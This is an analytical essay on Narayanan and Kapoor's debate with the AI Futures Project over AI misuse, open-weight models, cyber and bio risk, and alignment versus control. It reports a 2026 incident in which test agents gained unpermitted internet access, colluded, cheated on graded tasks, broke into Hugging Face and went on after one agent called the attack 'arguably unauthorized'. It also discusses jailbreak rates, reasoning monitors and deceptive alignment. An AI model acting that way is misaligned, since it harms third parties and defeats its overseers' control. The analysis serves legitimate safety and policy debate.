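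So the defences have to be on the recipient's side. Email filters catch suspicious patterns, browsers block known malicious sites, operating systems prevent unauthorised access, and training teaches employees what to look for. Engineers developed these defences over decades against human fraudsters, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. A developer could instead give the model more context, such as the user's search history, so that it could judge intent. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make matters worse, because it breaks the security rule of giving each part of a system only the access it needs, and creates a new store of personal data that attackers could steal.

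The 2025 version of the example goes further, with an attacker who uses AI to scan social media profiles, choose targets, write to them, and exploit their accounts with the passwords they give away. Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is true of scanning profiles and writing emails, but hardly of breaking into accounts with stolen passwords, which a model could reasonably refuse to do.

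Narayanan and Kapoor do allow exceptions. They say models should refuse to make child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They had originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. In a footnote, they accepted the correction but added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any emails is not. If a blanket refusal is sometimes worthwhile, then where the defence belongs depends on how much legitimate use the refusal would block, as well as on whether the model has enough context. Cullen (2024) came to a similar view in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements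 in either direction are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call refusal training "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix it. Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but did not succeed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, and more determined attackers might have more success against Claude. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that developers can make safeguards harder to bypass. Stronger safeguards would not stop the phishing email, though, because a model can write it without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

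Closed models have another advantage, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves pointed out in 2024. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of queries from one account, notice a pattern that no single query reveals, and suspend the account. It can't do this when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor's first argument against nonproliferation is that the knowledge needed to build powerful AI has already spread widely. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. Training a leading model is expensive, but states and rich companies can afford it, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training a given model takes less computing power. To keep its restrictions effective,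 a government would have to make them steadily more intrusive.

Even successful restrictions would create risks. If fewer companies sold models, more products would depend on each one, and attackers could exploit a single flaw across all those products, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study safety. And if a government had relied on keeping models scarce instead of building other defences, one leaked model could defeat the policy.

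Current estimates support the claim that powerful AI spreads quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

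Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, where the danger is most immediate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so open-weight models are probably even further behind the most capable AI in existence.

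These short lags arose while companies were free to release open-weight models, so they don't prove that a ban would fail. But they do suggest that one country could achieve little alone. If the United States had banned open-weight releases and everything else had stayed the same, the best open-weight model in December 2026 would still have been Kimi, about three months behind.

Restricting a model for a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, became available to everyone four or five months later. In this case, the restriction gave defenders time to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan accept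 the principle in their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they write that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run".

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are attacking a position that almost nobody holds. In its reply to the 2025 essay, the group says it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone, and that most attempts at regulation have spared open-source projects. The proposals it has in mind would regulate large companies or bind the United States and China by treaty. It expects corporate AI to become dangerous "long before" open-source AI does. But open models lag by three to seven months, so exempting them would soon let through the abilities that rules for companies were meant to hold back. The group can answer, correctly, that a few months would be a long time in the scenario it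 fears most, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

The group also disputes the claim that spreading AI widely makes a society better at responding to surprises. If a government wanted to tighten sanctions on foreign terrorists after a large attack, for example, it would find this easier with a few large banks to instruct than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The example works well for stopping an identified culprit, but Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about a different emergency, in which one of the few large banks itself fails.

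### Thompson's exception

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI and accepts its economics, but disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor say he considers AI abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that he thinks this justifies "extraordinary" regulations to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

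Thompson does not define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan give three features of an extraordinary intervention. It may act on anticipated harm rather than harm that has occurred. It may restrict people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product somebody else might misuse. Or it may bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

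By this standard they consider export controls on chips "modest" and think reasonable people can disagree about them. In 2025 they were more opposed, and listed such controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. They also see some use in voluntary testing of models before release, if it gives defenders time to prepare. Their main objection is to the further restrictions that might follow. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it works as well as it does because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, so they argue that anyone who proposes to restrict it should say in advance where the restrictions would end, whether at open-weight models, at government approval for every release, or at limits on where researchers may travel.

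Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier scares in which governments sought too much power. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself secret access to encrypted data, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

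Encryption is a convenient example for them, though, because it mainly protects people. It shows how governments can misjudge a technology, but it is a poor guide to tools that can carry out an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor do acknowledge that terrorists took up dynamite soon after its invention, and that the United States accepted more FBI surveillance in response.

### Finding the flaw first

The dispute over cyberattacks is about the offence-defence balance. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that finds software flaws tends to favour defenders, who can search their own systems and fix the flaws before attackers find them. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Anyone could download these tools, but they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems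 they test.

The early internet is a less reassuring example, because worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The response was to strengthen defences rather than restrict access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and that government help could plausibly have reduced the harm. They think AI might upset that balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

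Finding a flaw first may not be enough to protect users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could then read files and steal saved passwords from a user who loaded a malicious page. Defenders who use AI to find and fix more flaws may therefore also give attackers more clues to use before the updates arrive. Faster updates, which are the kind of measure Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would help. But giving both sides the same AI doesn't favour defence when attackers can use it immediately and defenders have to wait for a scheduled release.

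There is also some evidence against alarm. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. A month is not long, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the argument about restricting such abilities is already over. He reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as accepting that governments can no longer reserve those abilities for benign users.

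The AI Futures Project objects that none of this helps if the defender's AI is itself misaligned. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, China and the United States each rely on a misaligned AI for defence against the other, and the two AIs make a deal. The group allows in a footnote that defence might work if only some AIs were misaligned. A market with many different models could help in that case, since they might not all go wrong in the same way. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to concentration. But the group worries that alignment may be so difficult that every model ends up misaligned without a concerted effort, in which case variety would not help.

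### A job for governments that have not done it

Biological weapons are a harder case for resilience than software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make dangerous information easier to find, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. They want governments to intervene at those later steps with better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of access to dangerous materials, AI that assesses the risk of new compounds, and trusted experts who look for gaps in these defences. Such measures would also help against attackers who never use AI. They would place some burden on harmless laboratories, as extraordinary interventions do, though to a lesser degree. The history of software security offers little reassurance here, because a company can patch a program and restore its data from a backup, but deaths in an outbreak can't be reversed.

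Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. It requires legislation, money, cooperation between agencies, and action by many organisations, and the US federal government is not known for handling any of these well. Restricting a handful of AI companies is easier, since the president can sometimes do it alone, and more satisfying, since those companies created the risk. They think governments must either improve ordinary policymaking now or be forced later into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

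Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest on whether governments can put resilience into practice. A government that can't organise software patches for its hospitals may reasonably prefer a cruder policy that it can carry out, even if resilience would be better in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor can respond that enforcing nonproliferation would take at least as much competence, as well as China's cooperation.

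In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor counted it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But in 2024 they had written that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and that developers, who profit from AI's good uses, ought morally to bear some of the cost of its harmful ones. They knew of no legal tool to make developers do so. Without one, hospitals, schools and taxpayers pay to defend themselves against AI companies' products.

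### Policies both camps want

The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Both camps support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. In July 2025, participants at a workshop spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set out the views they shared with members of the *AI 2027* team in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

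They want developers of leading models to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test the systems both during training and at its end, and the law should protect outside researchers who study them. They all think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, so they want information about new capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. They also want governments to hire enough experts to follow what the companies are doing.

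The joint article also endorses part of the case for resilience. It says that defenders can use AI to prepare for cyberattacks and other threats, and that governments may need to coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves. It takes no position on licences or on the release of open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on the measures that both camps support.

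## Can AI be kept under control without solving alignment?

Defenders who use AI to protect a hospital or a power grid need to rely on it. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AI control means limiting and overseeing a system so that it does little harm even if it is misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor relied mainly on control in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

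### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate and that power matters instead. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In this sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, took its title from the same distinction.

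Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they dispute that capable systems must end up with enough power to cause a catastrophe. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep AI from gaining that power, so they work on alignment, hoping that an all-powerful AI would at least have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rely on an AI's goals, and want to stop it from gaining that much power.

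The AI Futures Project thinks that avoiding the word "intelligence" obscures a simple idea. It cites a half-serious 2017 paper that uses similar arguments to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. "Larger" has no exact meaning, so it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet still is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

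This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. It is a much weaker answer to the argument about power, because a prisoner can be far cleverer than the guards and still be in prison.

### Ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid two extremes. The first is relying on alignment alone, which leaves every safety decision to the AI while it runs. The second is having a person approve each action, which removes most of the benefit of automation, so people either approve everything without looking or lose business to a less careful competitor.

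Engineers already use many methods that fall between these extremes. They audit systems before release and periodically afterwards, and monitor them so that someone can intervene when one behaves unexpectedly. They give each system only the access its task requires, a rule known as "least privilege". They build fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and make actions reversible where they can. AI safety researchers have added other methods, such as having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

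In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to use such methods mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. They gave the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for caution, became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind and was about to shut down. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence, and an AI company needs no such licence to test a model on its own computers.

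Control is hardest in cases of "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears aligned during testing and turns harmful once it has more power or freedom. If the system is far cleverer than the people testing it, it might deceive them on any test they could devise. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, which developers should work on before and after release. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, and that better AI also helps to detect deception. These methods are reassuring only if the model isn't too much more capable than the people and tools that check it.

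### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to get far ahead of people who use AI, and they make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The second is that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers are far better than people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that. They argue that forecasting and persuasion depend so much on chance that trained people already do about as well as anyone can.

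These terms exclude a lot of evidence that might seem relevant. Beating the average member of the public at predicting elections doesn't count, because the AI has to beat a trained team. Nor does changing what people say they believe, unless the AI also persuades them to do something that hurts them. Narayanan and Kapoor make this last point about the persuasion tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of the tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others involved a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. The complaint is fair, because such tests provide little evidence about whether an AI could talk an engineer into switching off a safeguard.

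But the terms are loose enough to make an unwelcome result easy to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a number on "meaningfully", and they admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or overconfidence.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online critique of the essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. To show this for forecasting, an AI would have to beat trained human teams with software on geopolitical questions, by a margin both sides agreed on beforehand. For persuasion, it would have to be better than skilled human persuaders at getting people to act when they have something substantial to lose.

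The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting may be near its limit, but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. The political scientist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters in the 1980s and identified a small group who did better than the previous best. Around 2015, Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone writing in 1980, before either advance, might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get.

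This history weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less than it seems to, because in each case people improved by using better methods, and the comparison already allows people some tools. The prediction would fail if people no longer added anything to what the tools could do alone, as has happened in chess. A more serious problem is that the predictions cover only two skills, forecasting and persuasion. An AI could be mediocre at both but very good at breaking into computers.

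### Passwords and spies

The AI Futures Project also wants AI control. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But the group thinks control works best while AI is still close to human ability, and is mainly useful for gaining time to develop something better.

To explain why control would later fail, the group borrows a joke from James Mickens, who writes that everybody's adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. A good password is probably enough against an ordinary criminal, but nothing will help against Mossad. Ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders can assume that some of their tools, such as email filters, are not working against them, and that most attackers have limited resources and cannot overthrow the legal system that protects their victims. The group argues that a hostile superintelligence would violate all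 of these assumptions.

Intelligence agencies can't make such assumptions about each other, so they care a great deal about loyalty. The CIA has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is. The AI Futures Project compares alignment to this concern, and says its own strategy is to avoid making an enemy of Mossad.

The comparison better supports combining alignment with control than preferring alignment. Intelligence agencies can't be sure who is loyal, so they also limit what each employee may see, which amounts to least privilege. The group's case against control depends on AI becoming so capable that such limits no longer matter, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people using AI to keep up.

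### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI had meant to keep them offline, but they gained access to the internet, worked together without permission, and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says it did not affect the company's customer data or products.

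The incident tests the step in the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about, because capable systems gained power in the form of access that nobody had given them. Fortune (2026) reported concern throughout the AI world when the news broke, but people disagreed about what had failed.

Many safety researchers see the Hugging Face incident as a failure of alignment. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

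The tasks were very hard. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Instead of giving up, the agents usually looked for the answers elsewhere. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, and the break-in did not improve their scores, but they continued because their reasoning suggested, wrongly, that the grading software would also check their method.

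The test asked the agents to hack, but their written reasoning makes it hard to believe that they were only following instructions. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another stopped because the target was outside its task, then resumed when a different agent told it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

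If the fault lies in how OpenAI trains its models, better safeguards may only hide it. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a blog post that Kapoor and Narayanan cite for the safety community's view, argues that safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that nobody yet knows how to fix the training. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the hack. It has since begun training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

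### Safeguards that nobody switched on

Cybersecurity practitioners have mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, and much of what its own investigation found supports them. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the version it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

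These results are good news for control, with some reservations. Part of the hundredfold drop came from instructions, which influence what a model tries to do without limiting its access, so the drop is not purely a result about control. OpenAI assessed its monitoring after it knew what had happened. Such monitoring also depends on models writing down their reasoning in a form that people or software can follow, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

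An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. In Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, the emphasis is on how many chances OpenAI had to intervene over 64 days:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but did not shut them down |
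| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed a serious compromise, and OpenAI resumed testing after partial repairs |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI shut down the research models |
| 29 July | OpenAI found a last copy still running |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the incident was a failure of corporate responsibility. They object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned" because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and chose the safeguards. They argue that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence for it. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident.

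Their timeline is damning, though OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the alert in early July did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. They go too far when they say that a model's outputs simply result from human decisions. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and to prevent another attack, the company needs to know why its models did so. But courts can assign responsibility without settling the technical dispute, because a company can be liable for a badly trained model as well as a badly guarded one.

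In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos connects the three explanations. He argues that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. The second point counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 expectation that the market would reward good control. Customers can avoid an unreliable product, but Hugging Face had no such choice about OpenAI's test because it was not a customer.

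### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views in a September 2026 essay about loss-of-control incidents, in which AI agents act outside the limits set by the people running them. They call it their most substantial writing on AI safety since the 2025 essay and offer it as a middle ground between the safety and cybersecurity communities.

Besides their admissions about companies' precautions and about risks during development and testing, Narayanan and Kapoor say they underplayed how "jagged" AI's abilities are, meaning it can be far better at some things than at others. They therefore underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

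The admission about development affects the 2025 argument most. Because Narayanan and Kapoor located AI's benefits and risks mainly in deployment, they had concluded that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impacts. But the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was for internal research only, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers no protection against a model that causes harm from inside the laboratory. The admission about jaggedness also makes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion less useful for judging danger, since AI can become dangerous in one field without being superhuman at either.

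Kapoor and Narayanan still think extra money and effort would do more good in control than in alignment. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so the quickest improvement is to get companies to use them. Their argument is persuasive for the next few safeguards, because running an existing monitor is much easier than working out how to train a model that never cheats. It is less useful for deciding what to do once companies have adopted the obvious measures. They also agree that control is unsolved, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment.

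Kapoor and Narayanan want that investment to go into research on new methods, turning existing research into usable tools, and organisational changes that make companies use those tools. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier" because safety work is not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan think standards for how AI companies govern themselves should be a key way to do this. In 2025 they said that keeping control required no drastic policy or technical breakthrough. They now describe the need for technical and policy measures as urgent, though they have not withdrawn the earlier claim.

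Narayanan and Kapoor also count the early discovery of the agents' misbehaviour as support for their "continuity hypothesis", and add that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small. They credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies.

The evidence for continuity is weaker than they suggest. The attack was discovered before it caused serious harm, but only after the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on the 20th. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further incidents involving OpenAI that came to light later. More importantly, people know only about the incidents that agents failed to hide. These show that clumsy agents get caught, but not how often more careful ones would. The Hugging Face incident is a poor test of this problem,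 known as deceptive alignment, because the agents left so much of their reasoning in plain view.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a nonprofit research organisation, with Rishi Bommasani. In its founding statement, Kapoor and colleagues still describe AI as transformative but slow to change society, and add that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. They call for a broad portfolio of defences against AI's risks, with alignment as only one part and resilience, "the most neglected component today", at the centre. STABL will also continue Kapoor and Narayanan's tests of AI agents as researchers. These tests could give some warning if AI were about to exceed the near-human range in which the AI Futures Project, too, expects control to work.
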